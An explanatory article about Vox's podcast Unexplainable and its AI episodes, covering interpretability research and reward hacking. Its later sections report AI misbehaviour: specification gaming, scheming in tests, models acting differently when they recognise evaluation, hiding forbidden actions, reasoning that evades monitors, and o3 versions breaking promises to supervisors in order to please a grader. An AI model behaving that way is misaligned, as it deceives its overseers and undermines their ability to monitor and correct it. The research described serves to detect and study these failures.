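# Unexplainable, Vox's podcast on open science questions, and its episodes on AI

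## What is Unexplainable, and how does it report what science does not know?

*Unexplainable* is a podcast about questions that scientists have not answered. Vox, an American website that specialises in explaining the news, launched it in early 2021. Its host, Noam Hassenfeld, also reports many of the stories and composes the music. Since 2023, a handful of episodes have covered artificial intelligence, whose makers cannot fully explain how it works.

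An early episode came close to that subject. In March 2021, Vox introduced the new show by running an episode about smell in the feed of *Future Perfect*, an older podcast made by the Vox section of the same name, which covers large global problems. Scientists do not know how the sense of smell works, although dogs can sniff out cancer and other diseases. According to the episode's description, a scientist at MIT may have built a robot nose "without completely understanding how his invention works".

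A typical episode explores one question through interviews with the people who study it. A member of the team narrates, with Hassenfeld's music in the background. Most episodes run for 25 to 40 minutes. The smell episode is just under 29, but one on dark matter lasts 51. Some stories run as mini-series.

The show came out on Wednesdays for its first few years and now comes out on Mondays and Wednesdays. In April 2024, Vox's *Unexplainable* page listed the team as Hassenfeld, Byrd Pinkerton, Meradith Hoddinott, Mandy Nguyen, Cristian Ayala and Brian Resnick. A more recent version of the page no longer lists Nguyen and Resnick, and adds Jorge Just and Julia Longoria, who hosted the longest of the AI series.

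### What the show means by the unknown

Hassenfeld explained the show's purpose to Moskowitz in *Why we love unexplainable mysteries*, a September 2026 interview for *Scientific American*. The show launched in the middle of the pandemic, when people were arguing about how science works and how it should work. The team wanted to be honest that the people who do science have lives and make mistakes. He thinks the most important thing is to be transparent about those mistakes and open about what you don't know.

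Vox has been careful to reject the idea that scientists know nothing, which a show about open questions could easily suggest. In a piece for the show's third anniversary, it described science as a process of narrowing the gap between the questions people have and the tools they have to answer them. In many cases the gap looks closed. The piece also quotes the Yale physicist Priya Natarajan, who said of dark matter research in the first episode that "whatever we know is provisional".

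Unexplainable's episodes range from large questions, such as how big the universe is and how life started, to small and sometimes slightly silly ones, such as why people cry, whether yogurt should count as its own state of matter, and why some people can't burp. Hassenfeld told Moskowitz that the small questions are as unexplainable as the large ones. One of his favourite examples is that "we don't know how bicycles work".

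When Moskowitz pressed him on the bicycles, he narrowed his claim. The question is which physical theory explains why a bicycle stays up, and he thinks there is no simple way to say why it does. That is a much weaker claim than saying nobody knows how bicycles work, since people can design, build and ride them. The difference between making something work and explaining it matters a great deal for the AI episodes, and a headline can blur it.

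Hassenfeld has tried to sort out such differences himself. *Vox's Unexplainable explores Scientific American's biggest unanswered science questions*, by Feltman, Scoles and colleagues, is a joint episode published the day after the interview to accompany the magazine's special issue on "Impossible Questions". In it, Hassenfeld told Rachel Feltman, who hosts the magazine's own podcast, that his show discusses unanswered questions all the time but seldom asks why they are unanswered. He proposed four broad categories of reason, but warned that the list was not exhaustive and that some questions would not fit neatly.

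He began with the category he finds clearest, which is hard questions that researchers are already working on and that just need more research. His example, five years after the robot nose, was again smell, because scientists still don't know exactly why things smell the way they do.

More research will not settle everything, though. When Moskowitz asked him whether he had come across a mystery that nobody could answer even in theory, he was reluctant to name one, because people have solved many problems that once looked unsolvable. He did suggest the question of whether the whole observable universe sits inside a black hole, which would itself lie inside another universe. Smell and the black hole are both "unexplainable" in the sense of the show's title, but an episode about smell may be out of date in ten years, while the black hole question may never be answered.

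### Who owns the show

On 8 July 2026, James Murdoch's media and technology holding company, Lupa Systems, announced that it had completed its purchase of *New York Magazine*, the Vox Media Podcast Network and Vox (Lupa Systems, 2026). Manfredi (2026) reported in *James Murdoch's $300 Million Vox and New York Magazine Deal* that Lupa paid over $300 million for roughly half of the old Vox Media. The three businesses now form a Lupa subsidiary that keeps the Vox Media name and its longtime chief executive, Jim Bankoff. *Unexplainable* belongs to two of them. The podcast network, which has nearly 50 shows, produces it, and Lupa's full announcement lists it among Vox's own podcasts.

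A day after the sale closed, Variety's *Netflix Inks Exclusive Deal for Video Episodes of Vox Media Podcasts* (2026) reported that Netflix had bought exclusive rights to the video versions of *Unexplainable* and of *Switched on Pop*, a podcast from *New York Magazine*'s culture site, Vulture. The exclusivity covers only video, so the audio show can stay on the usual podcast apps. Netflix's *Unexplainable* (2026) page lists 20 episodes, the latest of which run 20 to 25 minutes. Their subjects include ticklishness, the colour of a tennis ball and bodies in a bog.

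Katz (2026) reports in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* that Vox laid off four employees in August and told staff it would concentrate on five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. Katz's source said the layoffs were unrelated to the change of owner. The list doesn't name technology, but AI stories could easily fit under the first two areas.

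The podcast network, by contrast, is growing. In November it agreed to a three-year deal to sell advertising for The Bulwark, an independent political news company. Fischer (2026) described the deal in *The Bulwark joins Vox Media's podcast network* as a step from serving mainly well-known individuals towards serving other media companies.

### Who has a stake in AI

Two financial ties matter to anyone who listens to Vox journalists discuss AI companies.

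On 29 May 2024 Vox Media announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reposted the announcement as *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024). ChatGPT can draw on the work of Vox and its sister titles, with credit to the brand and links back to it, and Vox Media uses OpenAI's technology to develop products for its audience and advertisers. The deal runs for several years and also lets OpenAI license archived articles to train its models, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024).

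The first AI series came out in July 2023, ten months before the announcement of the OpenAI agreement, and the 2025 episodes came out after it. It is unclear what has happened to the agreement since the sale. It covered The Verge, Eater and SB Nation as well as Vox, and Lupa did not buy those three. Lupa did not mention OpenAI in its announcement.

The other tie is through Future Perfect, whose writers appear in several of the AI episodes and whose team helped make one of the series. Private donors pay for part of the section's work. EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry lists the major ones: the Rockefeller Foundation in 2018 and 2019, James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. The forum is the online meeting place of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people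 in the movement worry about catastrophe from AI. The entry describes Future Perfect as covering news relevant from the movement's point of view.

McClave is the link to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI. The EA Forum entry on Anthropic lists him as an investor in two of its early funding rounds. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second of these, which raised $580 million. *Reason* reported in November 2022, after FTX went bankrupt, that Bankman-Fried had made large grants to several media outlets, including Vox.

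Vox Media has had a commercial agreement with one leading AI company, and a past donor to Future Perfect put money into another. The list of donors comes from a community wiki, which is not the best authority on funding, and it stops two years before the 2025 episodes. These ties are not evidence that anyone pressured a producer, but they are an added reason to check the episodes' claims about these companies against other sources.

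### The terms the AI episodes rely on

A neural network is a program made of many small units of arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number (a "weight") and adds up the results. It then usually applies one more simple step, such as turning anything below zero into zero, and passes a single number on. The units sit in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. A photograph goes in as a long list of numbers for the brightness and colour of its dots. The output might be one number, which the program treats as the probability that the photograph has a cat in it. No single unit recognises cats, because the network's behaviour depends on all its weights, and a large network has billions of them.

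A network's weights start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error and goes on to the next examples. After enough repetitions the network gives good answers, with luck even for photographs that were not in the training set. Engineers choose the examples, the measure of error and the size of the network, but they do not choose how the finished network arrives at its answers, and they may not know how it does so.

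A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, with a high one for "mat" and a very low one for "parliament". The training text already contains the right answer, so companies can train on enormous amounts of writing without anyone labeling it. To produce a reply, the program picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats.

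ChatGPT produces its text in this way, but prediction is only the first stage of its training. Companies then adjust the model's weights further to make it more likely to give answers that people rate highly or that solve a set problem. Without this second stage, the model would be as likely to continue a question as to answer it.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings nobody can explain. The term is a little misleading, because the workings aren't always hidden. An engineer who has a language model's weights can print every one and follow each multiplication that leads to a given word. But those billions of sums don't explain why the model produced that word, just as a complete record of someone's nerve signals wouldn't explain why they ordered tea. Many companies do keep their weights secret, but that is a separate problem, and publishing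 the weights would not explain how the models work.

How much of a neural network is a black box also varies. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a trained network performs, and they have explained some parts of some networks. In Hassenfeld's scheme, this looks like the same kind of question as smell, a hard one that people are working on and have partly answered. It also resembles the bicycle, because networks work well even though researchers can't yet fully explain how.

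### The AI episodes

- **12 and 19 July 2023:** *The Black Box*, two parts, on how little researchers can explain about AI systems and on the risks of relying on them.
- **January 2025:** "Will AI ever ... feel?", on whether a machine could have feelings.
- **March 2025:** *Good Robot*, four parts, with Longoria as host, on the people and stories that shape ideas about AI. The team made it in partnership with Future Perfect, and the last part, as Vox's *Unexplainable* episode notes put it, asks what "we actually do as our world gets populated with more and more robots".

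## What did the 2023 series say about how language models work, and what has been learned since?

The first episode of *The Black Box*, "Even AI's creators don't understand it", came out on 12 July 2023. Vox also published an edited interview from the series as an article, Hassenfeld's *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (2023). *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast, reran the 26-minute episode on 1 September as *We don't know how AI works…* (2023). Hassenfeld leads up to ChatGPT with two board-game programs, Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

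### Chess, Go and ChatGPT

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second and look up to 12 moves ahead, according to OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*. The program scored each position and picked the move that led to the best position its opponent couldn't prevent. Nobody could work through that search by hand, so even Deep Blue's makers could not predict its moves. But they had written the method and could say what each part was for.

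AlphaGo, from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to the episode, it learned the game largely by playing, which fairly describes part of its training but leaves out how much it relied on human play. DeepMind described an earlier version that January in a *Nature* paper by David Silver and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The researchers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then had the network play against versions of itself, and the improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. They used millions more self-play games to train another network to estimate who was winning.

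During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a human-programmed search through possible moves. The team used the network that imitated humans to suggest moves for the search, because it worked better there than the one improved by self-play. The episode's description fits a later program, AlphaGo Zero, much better. In 2017, that program started from random play and saw no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

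The contrast with Deep Blue still holds. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that its own network estimated a human player would choose about one time in 10,000. DeepMind could explain that the search had favoured the move, but not what the networks had detected in the position, because nobody had written down what they should look for.

People wrote even less of ChatGPT than of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's networks were part of a search procedure that people had designed, for a game with clear rules and a winner. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was essentially one large network that produced text a piece at a time.

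### What Bowman said nobody knows

The main claim about ChatGPT comes from Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who was also a researcher at Anthropic. He told Hassenfeld that anyone who looks inside such a system sees millions of numbers changing hundreds of times every second, but "we just have no idea what any of it means". He could explain any piece of Deep Blue's code in a few sentences, such as the part that looks seven moves ahead, but he could say only that some little numbers in ChatGPT go up and down and together do something involving language.

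Hassenfeld asked how that was possible if people had built the thing. Bowman answered that they hadn't, "in any deep sense". He compared training to growing a decorative hedge, which a gardener plants and clips into shape without understanding the plant's biology. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, gave a similar reply on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that October, in an exchange that *AI Has a Mind of its Own* reproduces. He said that people designed the learning algorithm, and that this was a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

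Bowman also called a new model a mystery box. The company that pays for the training can expect the new model to do more than the last one, but it doesn't know what the new abilities will be. A small model learns only simple patterns, such as putting "the" before a noun. The same code, run for longer on more computers and more text, produces a model that can rhyme or write a passable school essay.

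His most alarming example was GPT-4, which he said could at first do a decent job of walking a layperson through building a biological weapons lab. OpenAI was more cautious in its own paper. Its testers found that the early model could save people time by finding obscure public information, but OpenAI judged that access to the model was not enough for someone to make a biological weapon. The paper also contains some evidence against the idea of a mystery box, because OpenAI had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's average error at guessing the next word fairly accurately. Bowman allowed that researchers could predict some facts of this sort, but said they could not predict the important ones about what a model will be able to do.

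### Three kinds of knowledge

"We don't know how it works" is ambiguous. Researchers know how they train a model and can read every number in it, but they mostly don't know what procedure those numbers carry out. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, an essay from an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, makes the same distinction, saying that the field understands the training process and the layout of the network but not the algorithms a finished network runs.

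In January 2023 Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and four colleagues published a study of a very small network they had trained to add numbers that wrap round after 113, much as hours wrap round after 12. They had chosen the training examples and could print out all the weights, but they still didn't know how the network added. After a long analysis, they found that it had learned, without being given the method, to turn each number into angles, combine the angles using the rules of trigonometry, and read the answer off the result.

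The researchers did find the unknown procedure, but in a tiny network that did only one task. Bowman was talking about networks with hundreds of billions of connections. He thought that even if someone could explain a piece of one by staring at it for a few hours, explaining the whole network would need every person on Earth.

### Is the claim exaggerated?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the idea that AI systems are inscrutable "vastly exaggerated" in Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023), published the same month as the series. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, went much further, telling a committee of Britain's House of Lords that year that recent advances had resolved the black box problem.

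The mathematics of language models is all known. That is the simplest argument that there is no mystery, but knowing the mathematics doesn't help much with predicting what a model will do. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model will ever recommend a dangerous dose to someone who writes in Welsh. The hospital can use the arithmetic to find out what the model does with any particular message, but not what it would do with all the messages nobody has tried. By contrast, a programmer who wanted to know when Deep Blue would sacrifice its queen could look at how the program scored a queen and see that it gave the queen up whenever the search found something worth more.

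Researchers who study the insides of models were scathing about the investors' claim. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for a book opposing the building of superintelligent AI, collects their replies. Nanda wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The website promotes a cause, but most of the people it quotes work for the companies it criticises.

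AI companies still talk this way. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reported that the builders of generative AI admit they do not understand how their systems think, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported much the same the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. These admissions aren't wholly disinterested, because a company might enjoy sounding as if it has made something too clever to understand. The results of researchers' attempts to explain a model are better evidence.

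### What researchers could explain in 2023

Bowman described two approaches to interpretability. One is to take a finished model and work out what its numbers mean. The other is to build a system in which every piece means something from the start. He said both had turned out to be extremely hard and neither was moving fast enough.

He did allow for "the tiniest of exceptions" to his claim that nobody could see what concepts a model was using. One had appeared two months before the episode, in a paper by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, on how language models answer questions such as what the capital of Poland is. In several models, a key step was simple addition. Part of the network added a particular list of numbers to its internal state, which moved the state from "Poland" towards "Warsaw". Similar steps put words into capital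 letters or the past tense.

Bowman also thought that neural networks might be harder to understand than brains, since people have at least some intuition about how people think. But networks are far easier to experiment on. A researcher can record every number inside a network, run the same sentence through it a thousand times, and change a single number to see what happens. Most of the later progress depends on being able to do this, and neuroscientists can't do anything close to it with a person.

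### Finding features

The obvious first method, finding which texts make the output of one unit of the network (a "neuron") large, works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

In October 2023, three months after the series, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to separate the patterns. They recorded the activity of a small language model's neurons as it processed a large amount of text. Then they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each recording by adding together patterns from a long list. The training penalised it for using many patterns at once, which favoured patterns that were each useful on their own. Many had a clear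 meaning. One was active on DNA sequences and another on Arabic script. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

The following May, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Their longest list had 34 million features. One was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in several languages. To test whether the model used this feature, they raised it to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

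That experiment answers the strongest form of Bowman's claim, since the researchers could point to some of the numbers and say what they meant. But their list of features was incomplete, missing up to 35% of the variation in the activity they recorded at one point in the middle of the network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss in another way in June 2024. They made a list of 16 million features for GPT-4 and replaced some of its internal activity with a version rebuilt from those features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the features missed information it had been using.

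### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how its features affect one another, as well as what the features are. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for studying this, called circuit tracing, and Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The team began by training a substitute for part of the model, made of features that people could try to interpret. They then gave the model one prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature pushed the others, and the final answer, up or down. The resulting diagram had far too many arrows, so they removed the weak ones and grouped similar features by hand. Because the diagram describes the substitute, they checked it by changing features in the real model. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram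 showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and "Texas" leading to "Austin". The team swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95, using a different method from the one taught in school. One set of features estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. Another computed only the last digit, which is 5 because any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

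The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added up the tens. People explain addition this way, and the training text contains many such explanations. The model had learned to add from one kind of training example and to describe addition from another, and nothing in its training forced the two to match. The introduction to Pavlick's interview in Quanta Magazine states that language models cannot communicate the reasons for their decisions. More precisely, they can give reasons, but this experiment shows that those reasons can be wrong even when the answer is right, and that someone reading only the text could not tell.

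Adding two small numbers is a very simple task, and circuit tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Bowman's joke about needing everyone on Earth holds up fairly well, since a person needed a few hours to understand one diagram, for prompts of only tens of words.

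Researchers have made less progress on designing models to be understandable from the start. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. Each unit therefore had few connections, and the researchers could follow how the models did simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark. But such a model needs far more computing power than an ordinary one of the same ability, so models of this kind won't replace ChatGPT any time soon.

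### From full explanations to partial tools

Both of the leading company teams have since adopted more modest goals. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe, a much simpler method that takes a single weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with the weights tuned on labelled examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure whether its work helped.

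In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example of researchers learning something important about a model without explaining most of it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the model's responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns linked to this recognition. When they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse.

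Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years it had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

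Part of the reason is that the need has become more urgent. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

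The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into words. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to answer questions in plain English about their own internal activity. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the model's later output, averaged over a lot of text. This average provides a fixed way to turn the layer's contents into a list of words. In the Dallas example, a good lens should show "Texas" partway through, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that discards the noisiest parts of the average and more reliably picks up such intermediate steps. They asked readers to treat it like an early result a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

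Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems based on tools that put internal activity into words, according to Lindsey, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027.

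## Why did the series say that relying on AI is risky, and does the argument hold?

"In AI we trust?", the second episode of Vox's *The Black Box*, came out on 19 July 2023. Hassenfeld opens with clips of film villains such as HAL and the Terminator, then says that many researchers worry about something more likely and perhaps stranger, which he illustrates with a boat in a video game.

### The boat that never finished

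In 2016 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In this method, a program starts with more or less random moves, and training makes the moves that led to a high score more likely. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, expected the program to learn to finish the course. When he came back to check, the boat was circling in a lagoon, on fire and crashing into things, while its score went up.

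Amodei and Jack Clark explained why in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course, and the targets reappear after a short time. In the lagoon, the boat could turn in a large circle and hit three of them on every lap, just as they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% more than human players.

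The training favoured the lagoon because a boat could score more by circling there than by racing. In an invented example, each target is worth 10 points, and a boat that races properly hits 40 targets and finishes in 100 seconds, for 400 points. A second boat takes 10 seconds to reach the lagoon, hitting three targets on the way, and then circles, hitting three more every six seconds. After 100 seconds it has done 15 laps and has 30 + 15 × 30 = 480 points. A 100-point prize for finishing would put the racing boat ahead, with 500. But if the game lets the circling boat carry on for six more seconds, it completes another lap and has 510.

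A better repair would reward forward progress and subtract the same amount for going backwards. DeepMind (2020) described the CoastRunners targets as a "shaping reward", which a program collects on the way to its real goal, and warned that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. In the simplest version of that form, each position on the course has a value, and the reward for a move is the new position's value minus the old one's. The rewards therefore add up to zero for a boat that returns to where it started, whatever it did in between.

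The boat scored well on the measure but missed what the measure was meant to capture, which researchers call specification gaming. Hassenfeld uses a broader term, the alignment problem, for the difficulty of getting AI to solve a problem in a way its designers would accept. He blames people's expectations more than the AI. In a talk that the episode quotes, Amodei similarly said that the program had correctly solved the mathematical problem of getting the most points, but that nobody would want a passenger ferry to behave like that.

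OpenAI suggested letting the program learn from people playing the game, or having people judge its attempts. Companies now train chatbots partly on human ratings, which are harder to exploit than a count of targets. But a model can still exploit them by learning to give answers that merely look right to the rater.

### Why people would rely on it anyway

Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, was more worried about mistakes that look like good ideas. AlphaGo sometimes played brilliant moves that no Go master would have thought of, and a strange move in a board game harms nobody. In the real world, she said, a brilliant move could advance your goal while creating risks you don't know about, and the systems are so opaque that you can't even ask them what those risks are.

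Companies would still use AI systems because software costs less than people to screen thousands of applicants, set salaries or choose whom to fire. Piper thought a company might consider the savings worth an occasional disaster. A company that refused to use AI could lose customers to cheaper rivals. Armies are under similar pressure, since none wants to fight with weaker technology than its enemy. AI can also find answers that people can't, such as the shapes of almost all known proteins, which a Google system had predicted the year before.

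Piper imagined that people would stop checking the AI's recommendations if the early ones worked well. When a later one looked odd, they would assume that the AI had detected something they had missed. This uncritical trust would be dangerous even if the AI were neither hostile nor especially clever.

Most of this still holds, but people can now ask a chatbot about the risks of its own recommendation. A current chatbot will list them, and the list may be useful, but it may have little to do with how the model arrived at the recommendation. Claude, for example, described adding 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used. Being able to ask could make the problem worse, because a fluent explanation is more reassuring than none.

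Piper and the other main interviewee, Sigal Samuel, who writes about AI and ethics, were both Hassenfeld's colleagues at Vox. Outside experts appear only in clips from talks and other broadcasts, and nobody who was using AI for such decisions gets a chance to reply. The argument therefore relies heavily on its real-world cases, which Hassenfeld treats as further examples like the boat on fire.

### Amazon, Google and Uber

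In 2014 Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the team had trained it on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

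Amazon's program copied a pattern in the examples people gave it, so this isn't specification gaming in the way the boat was. Nobody had shown the boat how to circle a lagoon. OpenAI could have fixed that problem by changing how it scored the boat, but Amazon's engineers edited their program to ignore particular words and still couldn't be sure that it wouldn't find other signs of an applicant's sex, such as the verbs they used.

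Hassenfeld says Amazon only tested the program. Dastin's sources told him that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is still weak evidence of blind trust, because Amazon noticed the bias by 2015. The program also recommended so many unqualified people that executives lost hope and disbanded the team by early 2017.

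In the episode's Google example, the company's photo app labelled two black people as gorillas. Hassenfeld cites former employees who thought that Google may not have included enough black people in the training pictures. If so, Google's problem was missing data, whereas Amazon's data accurately reflected a male-dominated industry. Training reduces a model's total error, and mistakes about people who appear in few of the pictures add little to that total.

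Hassenfeld's account of Uber is partly wrong. He says that the company left jaywalkers out of the training data for its self-driving cars, and that one of the cars then killed a pedestrian. But investigators wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019), which describes a choice engineers made rather than examples missing from the data.

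The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was. It also wasn't programmed to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was heading anywhere. It could have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

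The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, so it began to slow the car gradually instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

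The crash offers little evidence about black boxes, because investigators could follow the software's labels and plans to a tenth of a second, and several of the faults lay in rules that engineers had written. But it is the best evidence in the episode for Piper's main worry. Uber was relying on the operator to catch the car's mistakes, and the NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least make the impact less severe.

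### The drone in Libya

For its military example, the episode says a UN panel determined in 2021 that an autonomous Turkish drone may have killed Libyan soldiers without a human ordering it to fire. "May" is fair, but "determined" is too strong. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that remotely flown drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces in 2020, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". As the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out, the panel did not say for certain that any of these autonomous weapons had killed a person.

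Experts disagreed about what the panel meant. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn says that the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, in an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, partly because missiles and artillery were hitting the same forces. The drone's manufacturer had advertised that its machine learning could respond to targets including people, but later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

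Even if a drone did attack people by itself, it would have been doing what its users programmed it to do, not finding a loophole. The case does give some support to Piper's point about competition. The UN panel called Turkey's advanced military technology a decisive element in the defeat of one side in western Libya. But that technology also included frigates, jamming equipment and ordinary drones, so nobody can say how much the autonomous weapons contributed.

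### Models that follow the grader

The episode sets aside AI that deliberately works against its users. That was a reasonable choice in 2023, but in September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden aims, reported behaviour consistent with "scheming" in controlled tests of several leading models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. The tests don't show how often models scheme in ordinary use.

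*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by the same two organisations published in July 2026, is closer to the story of the boat. Language models now go through reinforcement learning too, with an automatic grader in place of the game's score. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, and when it does, a model that does whatever it thinks the grader will reward looks exactly like one that does what its developers intend. In this study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart.

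The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents written like news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of computer code and company leaders who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style. The more the copies differed in favor of the style each one's grader was said to reward, the more the model was following the grader over its developers.

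Changing the model's information about the grader was important, because a single set of documents might only have made one style more familiar. The team also tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, and saw much smaller differences.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two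 versions.

None of these was the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. But the method gave sensible results for models whose behaviour the researchers already knew. One open model had a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, and a copy that another group had trained to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86.

The boat's program almost certainly had no notion of being scored. Training had just made some moves more likely. The late versions of o3, however, could reason about a grader and act on the result. When a user asked one of them for a random odd number, it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. It wasn't hostile, but it knowingly ignored the request, so it doesn't fit Hassenfeld's comparison of AI to an annoyingly literal genie.

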